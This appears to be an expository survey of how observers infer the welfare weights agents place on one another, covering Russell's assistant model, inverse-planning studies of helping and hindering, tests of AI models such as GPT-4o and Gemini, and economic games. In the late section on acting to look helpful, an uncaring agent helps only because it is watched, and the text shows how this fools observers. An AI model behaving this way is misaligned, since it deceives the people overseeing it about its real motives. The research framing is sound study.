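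Alice can take on Beth's dislikes in the same way. If Beth gives Carol a weight of −0.5, Alice acts as if her own weight on Carol were −0.25. An observer that studied only Alice and Carol would think Alice malicious, though she has nothing against Carol. Alice's own feelings about Carol can also cancel out those she takes on from Beth. If Alice's own weight on Carol is −0.25 and Beth's is 0.5, Alice will seem indifferent to Carol.

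*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) avoids the circularity by building utilities in levels. A person's level-0 utility is her own welfare. Her level-1 utility mixes her own level-0 utility with other people's, which is Russell's model with the weights rescaled. In an extension, her level-2 utility mixes level-1 utilities in the same way, and so on. Because each level uses only the level below, the calculation always ends.

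Suppose Alice gives two thirds of the weight to herself and one third to Beth, Beth divides hers the same way between herself and Carol, and Carol cares only about herself. At level 1 Alice's utility is ⅔A + ⅓B, so Beth counts half as much as Alice, and Carol doesn't count. At level 2 it is

⅔(⅔A + ⅓B) + ⅓(⅔B + ⅓C) = (4A + 4B + C) / 9.

Carol now counts a quarter as much as Alice, as in the circular model. But Beth counts as much as Alice, because Alice's level-1 utility already included Beth and level 2 adds her again. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allow the share given to others to shrink at higher levels. If Alice gives others a tenth at level 2, Beth's weight relative to Alice's own falls to 0.61 and Carol's to 0.06. So an observer's report that a third of Alice's concern goes to Beth means little without the level.

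### Learning the weights from relationships

In a group of twenty people there are 380 weights, each for how much one person values another, and an observer will never see most of those pairs together. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues reduce the problem by assuming that people value each other according to their relationships. Each person has six weights: for herself, kin, members of her group, everybody, people she has a give-and-take relationship with, and members of a wider cooperative circle, such as friends of friends. How much she values a particular person depends on the sum of the weights for their relationships, plus a personal term for anything else.

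Suppose Alice gives everybody a weight of 0.1, adds 0.2 for members of her group and adds 0.4 for kin. A stranger from another group gets 0.1, a stranger from her own group gets 0.3, and a cousin in her group gets 0.7. An observer that had learned these weights could predict how Alice would treat a cousin it had never seen.

The learner in the model also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so what it learns about one person helps it estimate the weights of the rest. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the learner in a simulated society of twenty agents in two groups. The agents chose whether to give up something so that someone else would receive a larger benefit, or which of two others should receive a benefit, and the amounts were new each time. The learner observed up to 2,000 choices, mostly by its own kin and group. It quickly learned the weights of those agents,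 but its estimates for the other group remained very uncertain. It also soon identified who belonged to the cooperative circle, but was slower and less accurate at identifying which pairs had a reciprocal relationship, because such pairs were rare.

The simulated agents chose by the same softmax rule that was built into the learner, and the learner's input included who was related to whom. The results therefore show that the learner can succeed when its model is right, but not how well that model fits real people. The simulated weights never fall below zero, so the simulation did not test whether the learner could recognise malice. The model counts kindness done in the hope of a return as part of the two reciprocity weights, which makes it hard to separate strategic concern from genuine concern.

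The relationship weights offer another explanation for Carol's lift. Alice may help friends of friends in general, in which case she would also drive a friend of Beth's whom Beth had come to dislike. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues discuss a similar ambiguity. Someone who is kind to a few members of another group may be impartial, or she may strongly favour her own group and happen to like those few. Seeing how she treats a stranger from the other group would help distinguish the two.

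Indirect concern may become direct. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* proposes that people learn by reinforcement how much weight to give others, and that they give someone more weight when considering that person's welfare turns out better than expected. If Alice enjoys Carol's company on the drives, she may keep giving her lifts after Beth and Carol fall out. The observer would then be right to infer that Alice cares about Carol now, but not that she did from the start.

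### What Alice believes Beth wants

So far Alice has responded to Beth's actual reward, which she cannot see. A more realistic model replaces B with B′, Alice's current belief about what Beth wants:

U(Alice) = A + a·B′.

Suppose Alice can throw Beth a surprise party, but doing so would leave Alice 1 unit worse off. The table shows what an observer would infer if it knew what the party was worth to Beth and assumed that Alice knew too.

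| Alice's real weight | Worth to Beth, as Alice believes | Real worth to Beth | What Alice does | Weight the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | −4 | Throws the party | Below −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | Does nothing | Below 0.25 |
| −0.5 | −4 | 4 | Throws the party | Above 0.25 |

In the first row, a kind sister looks hostile because she has made a sacrifice to do something Beth hates. In the second row, she could easily seem indifferent. In the last row, a malicious sister, who thinks Beth hates parties, looks kind.

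If Alice chooses sensibly, her choices depend on the weight she gives Beth's feelings multiplied by her belief about what those feelings are, so an observer needs separate evidence about either the weight or the belief. The observer could tell Alice what Beth actually thinks of parties and see whether she changes her plans. If she believed the news, a kind sister would cancel the party in the first row and throw one in the second, and the malicious sister would cancel hers. If Alice kept to her plans, she might enjoy parties herself.

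Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, build this kind of responsiveness into their definition of altruism. They treat a parent's altruism as a rule that determines the parent's preferences from the child's. One parent is more altruistic than another if the child would always prefer the first parent's choices, whatever the child's preferences were. If a father cooks fish every night for a child who loves it, an observer would have to see what he cooks for a child who hates fish to learn whether he is considering the child. But if he wrongly believes that the second child loves fish too, he will fail this test however much he cares.

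People often guess what others want by imagining themselves in the same position. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained artificial agents to do this. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from what it saw and did. It then applied the same predictor to what another agent saw and did, to estimate the reward it would have received in the other's place. The agent's social preference used this estimate instead of the other agent's real reward.

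In one game, called Escape Room, pulling a lever costs an agent 1 unit. If at least three of the five agents pull at once, a door opens and every agent standing at it gets 10. The highest possible total is 17. Agents that cared only about their own rewards never learned to pull the lever. The best of the agents that estimated each other's rewards reached 17, as did agents that could see the actual rewards. An agent that had gone through the door could recognise what it was worth to another agent.

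The estimates were accurate here because every agent had the same reward function. Mohamed and colleagues then gave agents different reward functions in Clean Up, a game in which agents eat apples that grow only if some agents clean a river for no reward. Two of the five agents valued each apple at 2, and the others valued it at 1. The agents that relied on estimates still shared the returns more evenly than those that saw the real rewards, and their total return was similar. But no group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more, even when it could see the real rewards. The experiment therefore could not show how much harm a false estimate does, and Mohamed and colleagues leave that question open. The test was also mild because every agent still liked apples, and a harder one would include an agent that apples make ill.

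A different error did more damage in another experiment, where each agent could see only the part of the map around it. Agents averse to inequality estimated the others' immediate rewards as accurately as before, but misjudged how well the others would do later. As a result, they reacted to inequalities that did not exist and largely stopped cooperating. Removing their estimates of how the others would do later partly restored cooperation. An observer that ignored what these agents could see might have concluded that they did not care about each other.

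An observer can make the same mistake when it judges what Beth wants. If it likes parties as much as Alice does, it will see the party as a kindness, even though Beth hates it. It will correctly infer that Alice means well, but it will also expect Beth to want another party.

### What an assistant should do with Alice's concern

Suppose an assistant serves both sisters and has learned that Alice gives Beth a weight of 0.5, while Beth cares only about herself. In Russell's example the assistant maximises the sum of the two combined utilities, which is

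(A + 0.5·B) + B = A + 1.5·B.

Beth now counts one and a half times. If the assistant has a concert ticket worth 5 to Alice and 4 to Beth, it gives the ticket to Beth, because that scores 6 and giving it to Alice scores 5. But Alice would have kept the ticket, since her utility is 5 if she goes and 2 if Beth does.

The table shows how many times each sister's own reward counts in the sum, compared with the reward of a stranger who doesn't care about anyone and whom no one cares about.

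| Weights | Russell's model | Circular model |
|---|---|---|
| Alice 0.5, Beth 0 | Alice 1, Beth 1.5 | Alice 1, Beth 1.5 |
| Both 0.5 | 1.5 each | 2 each |
| Both 0.9 | 1.9 each | 10 each |
| Alice −1, Beth 0 | Alice 1, Beth 0 | Alice 1, Beth 0 |

The divisor did not affect how either sister ranked her options, but it now matters a great deal. An assistant that used the circular model would favour a devoted couple ten to one over a stranger. An assistant using either model would also favour popular people. If ten people each gave Beth a weight of 0.5 and she cared only about herself, she would count six times.

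Russell accepts that a selfish person may end up with more than a kind one, but argues that the kind person would be at peace with this and would resist any transfer back. That does not follow if the assistant has chosen the division that maximises the sum. Suppose it divides £100 between the sisters, and each one's well-being is the logarithm of her money. It gives Alice £40 and Beth £60, whereas Alice would have kept £67 if she had divided the money herself. Moving a pound either way from the assistant's division barely changes the sum, so if a pound went back to Alice, she would gain about as much as selfish Beth lost. Alice would therefore welcome some of the money back. The same holds in Russell's example of a parent and a newborn baby, even if the parent gives the baby a weight of 2.

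Economists face this problem when they add up the benefits of public projects. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, gives the example of a couple who could rent a larger flat, with a study for her and a lounge for him, for an extra $250 a month. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. These amounts add up to $300, more than the extra rent, but if the couple take the flat and split the rent, both end up worse off. Each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them, and each also minds the other's loss. The $300 includes their pleasure in each other's rooms, so the calculation must also include their regret at each other's rent.

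Bergstrom cites a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina, where people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. In the published version of his paper, Bergstrom (2006) concludes that we should add up only the benefits people get for themselves, provided that their concern for others respects what those others want. The condition fails if, for example, Alice cares about Beth's safety but not about the pleasure Beth gets from motorcycling.

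The case for leaving out ill will is stronger. As Russell reports, the economist John Harsanyi argued that a utilitarian should ignore preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, because having goodwill towards one person doesn't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Suppose three neighbours each give Beth's reward a weight of −0.5. If an assistant added up everyone's combined utilities, Beth's own reward would count for 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the assistant would try to make her worse off because her neighbours wish her ill. The passage Russell quotes concerns only ill will, so leaving out goodwill as well needs the separate argument about counting people more than once.

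To leave out only ill will, the assistant would have to separate it from weak concern. Suppose Alice's envy is a weight e on the gap between Beth's reward and her own, and c is how much she cares. Then, in a simplified version of Russell's formula,

U(Alice) = A + c·B − e·(B − A) = (1 + e)·A + (c − e)·B.

If c is 0.8 and e is 0.3, this is 1.3·A + 0.5·B. An Alice who had no envy and gave B a weight of 0.38 would rank her options almost exactly the same way. If the assistant removed the envy, it would give the first Alice's concern for Beth a weight of 0.8 and the second's 0.38, although it had seen them do the same things. Russell also warns that pride and envy may be essential to self-esteem, so removing them could cause other problems.

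An assistant could avoid these problems by adding up only people's own rewards, but it would then oppose some sacrifices that people want to make. Suppose a mother gives her baby's reward a weight of 2 and wants to give up 4 units so that the baby gains 3. The sum of their own rewards falls by 1, so the assistant would advise against it. Yet the baby gains, and so does the mother once her concern for the baby is counted, since −4 + 2 × 3 = +2. Bergstrom accepts that a test based on private benefits can reject changes that would leave everyone better off in this sense. He also cites the economist Michael Hanemann, who objected that a value people hold out of altruism is as legitimate as any other. Philosophers raise a similar objection to utilitarianism, and *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent* points to Michael Slote's influential version. Most people think that a person may give up a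 larger good of her own for someone else's smaller one, but a rule that maximises total welfare forbids this.

The assistant could add up people's own rewards by default, and depart from the result only when everyone who would lose from the change agrees to it. Alice keeps the concert ticket, because she would lose 5 by giving it up and gain only 2. The mother makes her sacrifice, because she agrees to it. The assistant does not help the neighbours hurt Beth, because Beth does not agree. It needs to infer people's weights only when it has to act before it can ask them whether they agree. If it then estimates a weight too high, someone will lose something she wanted to keep.

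Agreement counts for less when it is based on a mistake. Suppose Alice gives Beth's welfare a weight of 0.5, and wants to give up a holiday worth 4 to her to pay for a party that she thinks is worth 10 to Beth. She expects a net gain of −4 + 0.5 × 10 = 1, but Beth hates parties. An assistant that knows this and is free to say so should tell Alice before it cancels the holiday.

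## A helper and a hinderer in a maze

People often judge within seconds whether one agent is helping another, even when the agents are only shapes on a screen. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) explain these judgments as inverse planning. On this account, we infer each agent's goal by assuming that it plans sensibly. The rival explanation is that we recognise certain patterns of movement, such as one shape pushing another in the direction it was already going.

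The experiment compared the two explanations using short videos of two agents in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. One agent, Small, wanted to reach either the flower or the tree, and about 40% of its moves failed. The other, Large, always moved where it meant to and could push Small around. Half of the scenarios also had a boulder that only Large could move. Large's goal could be to reach the flower or the tree, to help Small, or to hinder Small.

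In the model, a Large that wants to help or hinder has the reward

ρ × Small's expected reward − the cost of Large's own action.

The number ρ is Large's welfare weight on Small, positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. Moving subtracts 1 from an agent's reward, and staying put subtracts 0.1. Large predicts Small's moves by working out how Small would plan. Small expects Large to move more or less at random, so it never plans on being helped. An observer using the model calculates how likely the movements it has seen would be under every combination of the two agents' goals, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each goal.

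In the formula, Large wants nothing for itself except to save effort. Large either pursues its own object or devotes itself entirely to Small's success or failure, so the model cannot represent someone who helps a stranger with a suitcase on the way to her own train. Because the model averages over many values of ρ, it estimates whether Large is helping but not how much Large cares.

### What one helpful act shows

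Suppose Large makes a single choice, whether to clear a boulder from Small's path. Clearing it lowers Large's reward by 1 and raises Small's by 3, while leaving it changes neither. The observer knows what Small wants, thinks Large is equally likely to place a weight of 1, 0 or −1 on Small's reward, and assumes Large chooses by a softmax rule with β = 1.

Clearing the boulder is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to a caring Large with a weight of 1, −1 to an indifferent Large, and −3 − 1 = −4 to a malicious one. The softmax rule turns these values into probabilities of 0.88, 0.27 and 0.02 that Large clears the boulder. If Large does clear it, the observer divides each probability by their total, 1.17, to get its new beliefs. The probability is now about 0.75 that Large cares about Small, 0.23 that it is indifferent, and 0.02 that it is malicious.

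The result depends on how much difference the act makes. If Small would almost certainly have reached its goal anyway, and Large's help gains it only 0.2, the three probabilities are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29. The observer then learns very little, because even a caring Large would usually not have made the effort to help.

### How well the model matched people

Twenty adults watched videos of 24 scenarios, each stopped at four points. After each of the 96 clips, they chose Large's goal from the four possibilities. Ullman and colleagues compared the viewers' average judgments with the inverse-planning model and a model based on ten movement cues, such as Large's distance from Small and whether that distance was changing. The table gives the correlation between each model's judgments and the viewers', where 1 would be a perfect match.

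| Large's goal | Inverse planning | Movement cues |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help Small | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder Small | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cue model did slightly better than inverse planning when Large wanted an object, and both models detected that Large had some social goal. But the cue model was poor at distinguishing helping from hindering, where its correlation with the viewers' judgements was 0.44, compared with 0.73 for inverse planning. After the full videos, inverse planning's top-ranked goal matched the viewers' in 23 of the 24 scenarios.

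The comparison favors the cue model in one way, because Ullman and colleagues fitted it to the viewers' judgments. When they fitted it only to scenarios without a moving boulder and tested it on the others, its correlation fell to 0.42. The comparison also puts the cue model at a disadvantage, because none of its ten cues recorded whether Small was getting closer to the flower or the tree, which is an obvious thing to look for when deciding whether someone is helping. With a better list of cues, the model might have done better.

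In one scenario, Small is about to enter the room with the flower when Large comes up from behind, pushes Small one step closer, and goes off to the tree. Viewers took the push as strong evidence that Large was helping, but under the model it was not, because Small was already so close that it didn't need the push. Perhaps people treat even a needless push as a sign of goodwill. Ullman and colleagues also point out that people often help with a goal they think is probably hopeless, whereas the model's helper acts only if there is some chance that Small will benefit.

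All these results measure how well the model agrees with viewers. They show that inverse planning is a good account of how people judge, but people could share the model's mistakes.

### Helping towards one goal or hindering from another

In the boulder example, the observer knew what Small wanted. Now suppose the observer doesn't know, and Large pushes Small a step towards the flower and away from the tree. Large loses 1 by pushing. Small gains 3 if it wants the flower and loses 3 if it wants the tree.

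Large's choice depends on its weight multiplied by Small's gain, and 1 × 3 equals −1 × −3. A caring Large therefore pushes 88% of the time when Small wants the flower, and a malicious Large pushes just as often when Small wants the tree. The observer cannot tell the two cases apart from these pushes alone, however many it sees.

The observer can break the tie by watching Small when Large is not around. In the table, Small is equally likely to want the flower or the tree at the start, and when alone it has an 88% chance of stepping towards the one it wants.

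| What the observer has seen | Large cares | Large is indifferent | Large is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| The push | 38% | 23% | 38% |
| The push, and Small alone taking one step towards the flower | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| The push, and Small alone taking two steps towards the flower | 74% | 23% | 3% |

We can infer from the push alone that Large probably isn't indifferent to Small, but not whether it wishes Small well. Small's own steps then show whether the weight Large places on Small's reward is positive or negative. The probability that Large is indifferent stays at 23%, because an indifferent Large would push equally often whatever Small wanted.

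It matters that Small is alone, because an agent's movements before a hinderer makes contact with it may reveal more about where it is trying to go. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021) note in *PHASE* that the agent's destination is often unclear after contact.

Where an agent looks can also reveal its goal. In a well-known experiment, infants watched a puppet struggle to climb a hill while one character bumped it up and another bumped it down. The infants tended to reach for the helper, but critics thought they just liked seeing the puppet bounce. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) tested whether infants were responding to the help or the bouncing, and concluded that their preference depended on the climber gazing towards its goal.

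Some acts reveal the sign even if the observer never learns Small's goal. If a boulder blocks the only way out of Small's room, clearing it helps Small reach either object, and the probabilities are again 75%, 23% and 2%. Trapping Small in a corner far from both objects hinders it whichever one it wants. An observer that cannot tell what someone wants should therefore give most weight to acts that would help or harm them whatever they wanted.

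### Adding physics

*PHASE* is a set of 500 animations in which two agents move among walls, coloured landmarks and objects they can carry. The agents differ in strength and see only what is in front of them. Each has a social weight α of 1, 0 or −1 on the other, and its reward is

(1 − |α|) × success at its own goal + α × success at the other's goal,

with an adjustment for the cost of acting. At a weight of 1 or −1 the agent's own goal drops out, so these agents, like Large, never care a little.

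Netanyahu and colleagues built an inverse-planning program called SIMPLE to infer the agents' goals, weights and strengths together. Strength matters because an agent that stands by while another struggles with a heavy ball may not care, or may be too weak to move it. SIMPLE starts with 15 guesses and simulates the movements each would produce. It then revises the guesses, concentrating on stretches where the simulated and real paths differ most.

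On 100 test animations, SIMPLE identified 87% of the goals and 88% of the relationships, which could be friendly, neutral or adversarial. The best result from either of two neural networks was 49% for goals and 77% for relationships. Like the learner in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulated society, SIMPLE had the advantage of a correct model, since it simulated the agents with the same kind of planner and physics engine that had produced the animations.

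A correct relationship label doesn't always mean a correct weight. *PHASE* labels two agents friendly if either cares about the other, but also if neither does and they want the same thing. Two agents that want the pink ball in the same corner will carry it there together and get the friendly label, but if one changed its mind about the ball, the other might stop helping it. Likewise, two agents that want the ball in different corners are labeled adversarial even if neither has any ill will.

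SIMPLE sometimes makes the corresponding mistake. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it against 200 people on the same 100 animations. When the agents were competing for an object, SIMPLE identified 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the average person. In one animation, the green agent steals a ball to take it to its own landmark. SIMPLE correctly infers the red agent's goal, but gives weight to the possibility that the green agent only wants to keep the ball from reaching red's landmark. An assistant that made this mistake would attribute malice to someone who only wanted the ball, and might expect them to keep obstructing the other agent after getting it.

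SIMPLE also generates only explanations in which at most one of the two agents has a social goal, so it cannot represent mutual concern like that of Alice and Beth.

### Testing AI models

Ying and colleagues gave the same animations to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025, and to SocialGNN, a neural network trained on *PHASE*. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the distribution of people's answers. SIMPLE's correlation with people was 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, while the other models' correlations were below 0.6.

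SocialGNN got the relationship wrong in every animation where the agents competed for an object. Two agents pulling a ball in opposite directions stay close together and move with it, much as they would if they carried it together, and SocialGNN often classified the struggle as cooperation. Gemini also did badly on these animations. Ying and colleagues suggest that Gemini lacks physical common sense, but they tested only one model of this kind, with one prompt and default settings. Later models may do better.

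People were less reliable than earlier results had suggested. In the 2021 study, viewers' most common answer was right for 97% of goals and 99% of relationships. In 2026, the average individual was right for 78% of goals and 89% of relationships. The most common answer hides the minority's mistakes, so individual scores are a fairer standard for a single AI observer.

In the animations the agents know each other's goals, so nobody hinders by mistake. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) allows for such mistakes in a test that takes place in simulated homes. In the paper's example, a woman puts away a book that was on a colleague's desk. She may be tidying up for him, or hiding the book from him. If we had heard him ask her where it was, we would suspect she was hiding it, because she would know he wanted it.

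Each question in the test includes some information that the behaviour alone doesn't reveal. In one, Kevin is looking for a magazine, and Jessica sends him to a cabinet that doesn't contain one. The question is what Jessica is trying to do if she knows what is in the cabinet. Without that condition, she might have been trying to help. People answered 94% of the questions about helping and hindering correctly, while GPT-4o got 40% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 44%. Guessing among the three options would have scored about 33%. The models often failed to distinguish deliberate hindering from a failed attempt to help.

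These models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but the remedy that Shi and colleagues tried may stay useful for longer. They asked GPT-4o how likely Jessica's words and actions would be if she wanted to help, and how likely if she wanted to hinder, and then applied Bayes' rule. This replaced asking GPT-4o directly what she wanted. GPT-4o was better at predicting what a hinderer would do than at recognising one, and the new method, with another model describing the videos, raised the score to 68%.

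Another approach is to train models on human judgments. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) showed people three clips of everyday interactions at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Training video models on nearly 50,000 answers made them group the clips more like people do, and the improvement carried over to abstract animations. But a model could learn which scenes people find similar without learning to infer what each agent wants, so it might still mistake help for hindrance when both involve the same movements.

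### Acting so as to look helpful

An agent may mean well but do nothing that shows it. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the maze as a kitchen, with a robot in place of Large and a weak cube of cheese in place of Small. In one animation, the cheese reaches the tile it wants without any help. The robot, which would have helped if necessary, goes to another tile and looks as though it only wanted to be there. When robots of this kind simply followed their best plans, viewers identified them as helping in only 6% of their answers.

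The paper's program instead searches for an animation that keeps a simulated observer as sure as possible, from start to finish, that the robot is helping. This observer uses the inverse planning of *Help or Hinder*, with a few additions. In a test with 98 people, participants judged that the robot was helping in 73% of their answers about these animations. For hindering, the program raised the share of correct answers from 29% to 62%.

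This is good evidence that inverse planning predicts what people find convincing, but weaker evidence that a real robot could make its intentions clear. A real helper controls only its own actions, whereas the program also chose where the characters started, what the cheese did and whether its moves succeeded.

Chandra and colleagues also used the program to create this ambiguity over goals deliberately. They generated two scenes leading up to the same push, in which the robot shoves the cheese east. In one, a table blocks the short way to the pink tile, and the cheese is taking the long way round. The push moves it along its route, so the robot seems to be helping. In the other, the cheese is heading straight for the pink tile and the push takes it further away, so the robot seems to be hindering. They also generated an animation in which the robot seems helpful at first but turns out to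 be hindering. It pushes the cheese onto the pink tile, keeps pushing, and traps it against the wall.

An agent that wants to show that it cares can choose a way to help that lowers its own reward more. If clearing the boulder lowered Large's reward by 2 instead of 1, the observer's belief that Large cared would rise to 85% instead of 75%, though Small would be no better off. But an agent that doesn't care can also help in order to look caring. Suppose that Large knows it is being watched and that looking helpful adds 4 to its reward, whatever its real weight. When clearing the boulder lowers its reward by 1, a caring Large will clear it almost every time, an indifferent one 95% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. An observer that saw Large clear the boulder and knew about this motive would put the probability that Large was caring at 41%, indifferent at 39% and malicious at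 20%, while one that overlooked the motive would still be 75% sure that Large cared.

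## Dividing money with a stranger

People who know they are being watched may help only to look caring. Economists try to remove such motives by giving people simple choices in which generosity brings no reward. In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has to accept the decision. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, in which case neither gets anything. Even a selfish player therefore has a reason to offer something in the ultimatum game, but not in the dictator game.

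Some dictators give anyway. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that researchers often attribute this to altruism, norms of fairness or the giver's concern for her self-image. The game rules out some motives for giving but leaves more than one possible.

### Caring about someone or expecting to meet them again

Unlike the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma gives both players a choice, and each player's payoff depends on both choices. Each player can cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

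A selfish player who plays once will defect, because defecting earns her 5 instead of 3 if her partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. If she plays the same partner repeatedly, and he cooperates until she defects and then always defects, her choice depends on her discount factor, the number by which she multiplies a payoff for each round she has to wait for it. At a discount factor of 0.5, cooperating throughout (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …) and defecting from the start (5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) are both worth 6. At any higher discount factor she cooperates, even though she doesn't care about him.

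Now suppose a player plays only once but gives her partner's reward a welfare weight of w. If he cooperates, she gets 3 + 3w by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so she cooperates when w is above 2/3. If he defects, she cooperates when w is above 1/4. So when w is above 2/3, she cooperates whatever he does.

If both women play a long series against a partner who always cooperates, their records will be identical. An observer could tell them apart by announcing, just before one round, that it is the last and that nobody will find out what they chose. Only the selfish player would then defect. If she had known from the start when the series would end, she might have defected earlier. The records would also differ if the partner defected first, because the selfish player would stop cooperating and the caring one would keep cooperating.

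The two motives can also combine. A selfish player with a discount factor of 0.4 defects in the repeated game, and a welfare weight of 0.2 is much too low to make anyone cooperate in a single game. But a player with both that discount factor and that welfare weight will cooperate in the repeated game. An observer that treated each round as a separate game would estimate her welfare weight at more than 2/3.

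Some people cooperate on principle, and it is not obvious whether a principle belongs in a person's utility function or in her strategy. We often value honesty for its own sake, and many people would stay honest after it stopped benefiting them, which suggests putting it in the utility function. But honesty is hard to express as a value placed on outcomes, since few of us want the world to contain as many honest statements as possible. An observer that puts cooperation in both places may count one motive twice. At a discount factor of 0.8, the selfish player gets 15 from cooperating and 9 from defecting, so her concern for the future fully explains why she cooperates. Adding a large welfare weight would fit her record just as well, but would wrongly predict that she cooperates in the last round.

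### Why a fixed pot misleads

The ordinary dictator game removes future benefits as a reason to give, but it doesn't separate concern for the recipient from dislike of being ahead. If the pot is £10, each pound given, up to £5, makes the recipient £1 richer and narrows the gap between the two players by £2. Suppose one dictator gives the recipient's money a welfare weight of 0.6. Another gives it no weight, but counts each pound of being ahead as a loss of 0.3. Giving away a pound reduces the first dictator's utility by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the second's by 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, so we can't distinguish them by their choices among gifts of up to £5.

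Stanley and colleagues, whose work on judging other people's motives was discussed with Freeman's proposal, avoid this by letting the total vary. Their chooser picks one of two splits, written with her own payoff first, so 3/5 means 3 for her and 5 for the other person.

| What the chooser cares about, besides her own payoff | 3/3 or 3/5? | 3/3 or 3/1? |
|---|---|---|
| The other person doing well | 3/5 | 3/3 |
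| Equality | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| The other person doing badly | 3/3 | 3/1 |
| Nothing | Either | Either |

The first choice separates altruism from dislike of inequality, because giving the other person 2 extra units costs the chooser nothing but leaves her with less than he has. The second separates dislike of inequality from malice. Mixed motives are harder to infer. If she gives a weight of 0.3 to each unit the other person receives and a weight of −0.4 to each unit by which she is behind him, she will choose 3/3 and seem not to care about him.

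Even when the totals vary, we cannot tell malice from a wish to do better than the other person if that wish is equally strong whether she is ahead or behind. As with Alice's envy of Beth, the wish looks just like a lower weight on his payoff. Stanley and colleagues avoid this problem by using one weight for being behind, which they call envy, and another for being ahead, which they call guilt.

### Learning what a stranger wants

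In their first experiment, 83 people watched four computer-controlled characters choose between splits, and predicted what each would choose next. Each character gave fixed weights to its own payoff and the other player's. The table shows how an observer that knew the four types could identify a character from two choices, using Bayes' rule and a softmax rule with β = 1. The character first takes 4/1 over 3/5, then 4/4 over 3/1.

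| Character | Weights on own and other's payoff | Before | After the first choice | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 and 1 | 25% | 2% | 6% |
| Selfish | 1 and 0 | 25% | 36% | 69% |
| Competitive | 1 and −1 | 25% | 49% | 15% |
| Masochistic | −1 and 0 | 25% | 13% | 9% |

After the first choice, the competitive type looks most likely, because that choice leaves the other player 4 units worse off. The second choice makes the selfish type most likely, since a competitive player would probably have given up a unit to keep the other player at 1.

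The Utility Bayesian Model of Stanley and colleagues does the same for 441 combinations of the two weights instead of four, and carries its updated probabilities into the next round.

The researchers tested how well the Utility Bayesian Model matched the participants' predictions, using a score in which lower is better. It scored 5,811. A version that never updated its first beliefs scored 10,684, and one that remembered only the latest choice scored 12,058. If all 83 participants made the full 160 predictions, both versions did worse than a rule that gave every answer a 50% chance, which would have scored about 9,200. A more demanding comparison was with more than 15,000 models that sorted characters into a few types, the best of which scored about 8,470. Assuming the same number of predictions, the Utility Bayesian Model did as well as if it had given each participant's answer a 65% chance,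 and the best model with types did as well as if it had given each a 53% chance.

This is good evidence that people judge strangers by degree, at least when they can watch the same stranger many times and only two weights matter. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead sort strangers into types when they have less information or less time to think.

### What people wanted for each other

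In the second experiment, 73 students played one another online in groups of four to eight. They took turns choosing between splits and privately predicting someone else's choice. Each game had four payoffs, each a random whole number from 1 to 5, so there were 625 possible games. Each student gave about 120 answers and had eight seconds for each.

Stanley and colleagues then compared 526 utility functions, which they built by switching 17 features on or off. They ranked the functions by how well they fitted the answers, with a penalty for each extra parameter. In simulations, this procedure reliably picked out the function that had generated the data when there were at least as many answers as the students gave. The winner was

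utility = s·(own gain)^x + w·(other's gain)^y − e·(amount behind)^z − g·(amount ahead)^z.

A gain is what someone would get from this option minus what they would get from the alternative. The numbers s and w are the weights on the chooser's own payoff and the other player's, e is envy and g is guilt. The exponents x, y and z allow large amounts to count more or less than proportionally. The table gives the average weights in the students' choices and the average weights they expected in others before seeing them play.

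| Weight | In their own choices | Expected in others |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (s) | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Other's payoff (w) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Being behind (e) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Being ahead (g) | 0.26 | −0.04 |

About two thirds of the students put a positive weight on the other player's payoff, but they weighted their own much more. Stanley and colleagues put the ratio at nine to one, averaged over the 30 students who remained after excluding those with a negative weight on either player's payoff. This figure depends heavily on how one averages. The same students gave themselves 75.5% of the combined weight on average, which is only about three to one. The average ratio is higher because a few students who hardly care about the other player have very large ratios. For example, if one student's ratio is 2 to 1 and another's is 16 to 1, the average ratio is 9 to 1, but the average share is 80%,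 or about 4 to 1.

The ratio also depends on the stakes. The average exponent was 0.83 for the chooser's own gains and 1.34 for the other player's, so the other player's gains counted for relatively more as the stakes grew. With those exponents, a student whose ratio was 9 to 1 for gains of one unit would have one of about 4.4 to 1 for gains of four units.

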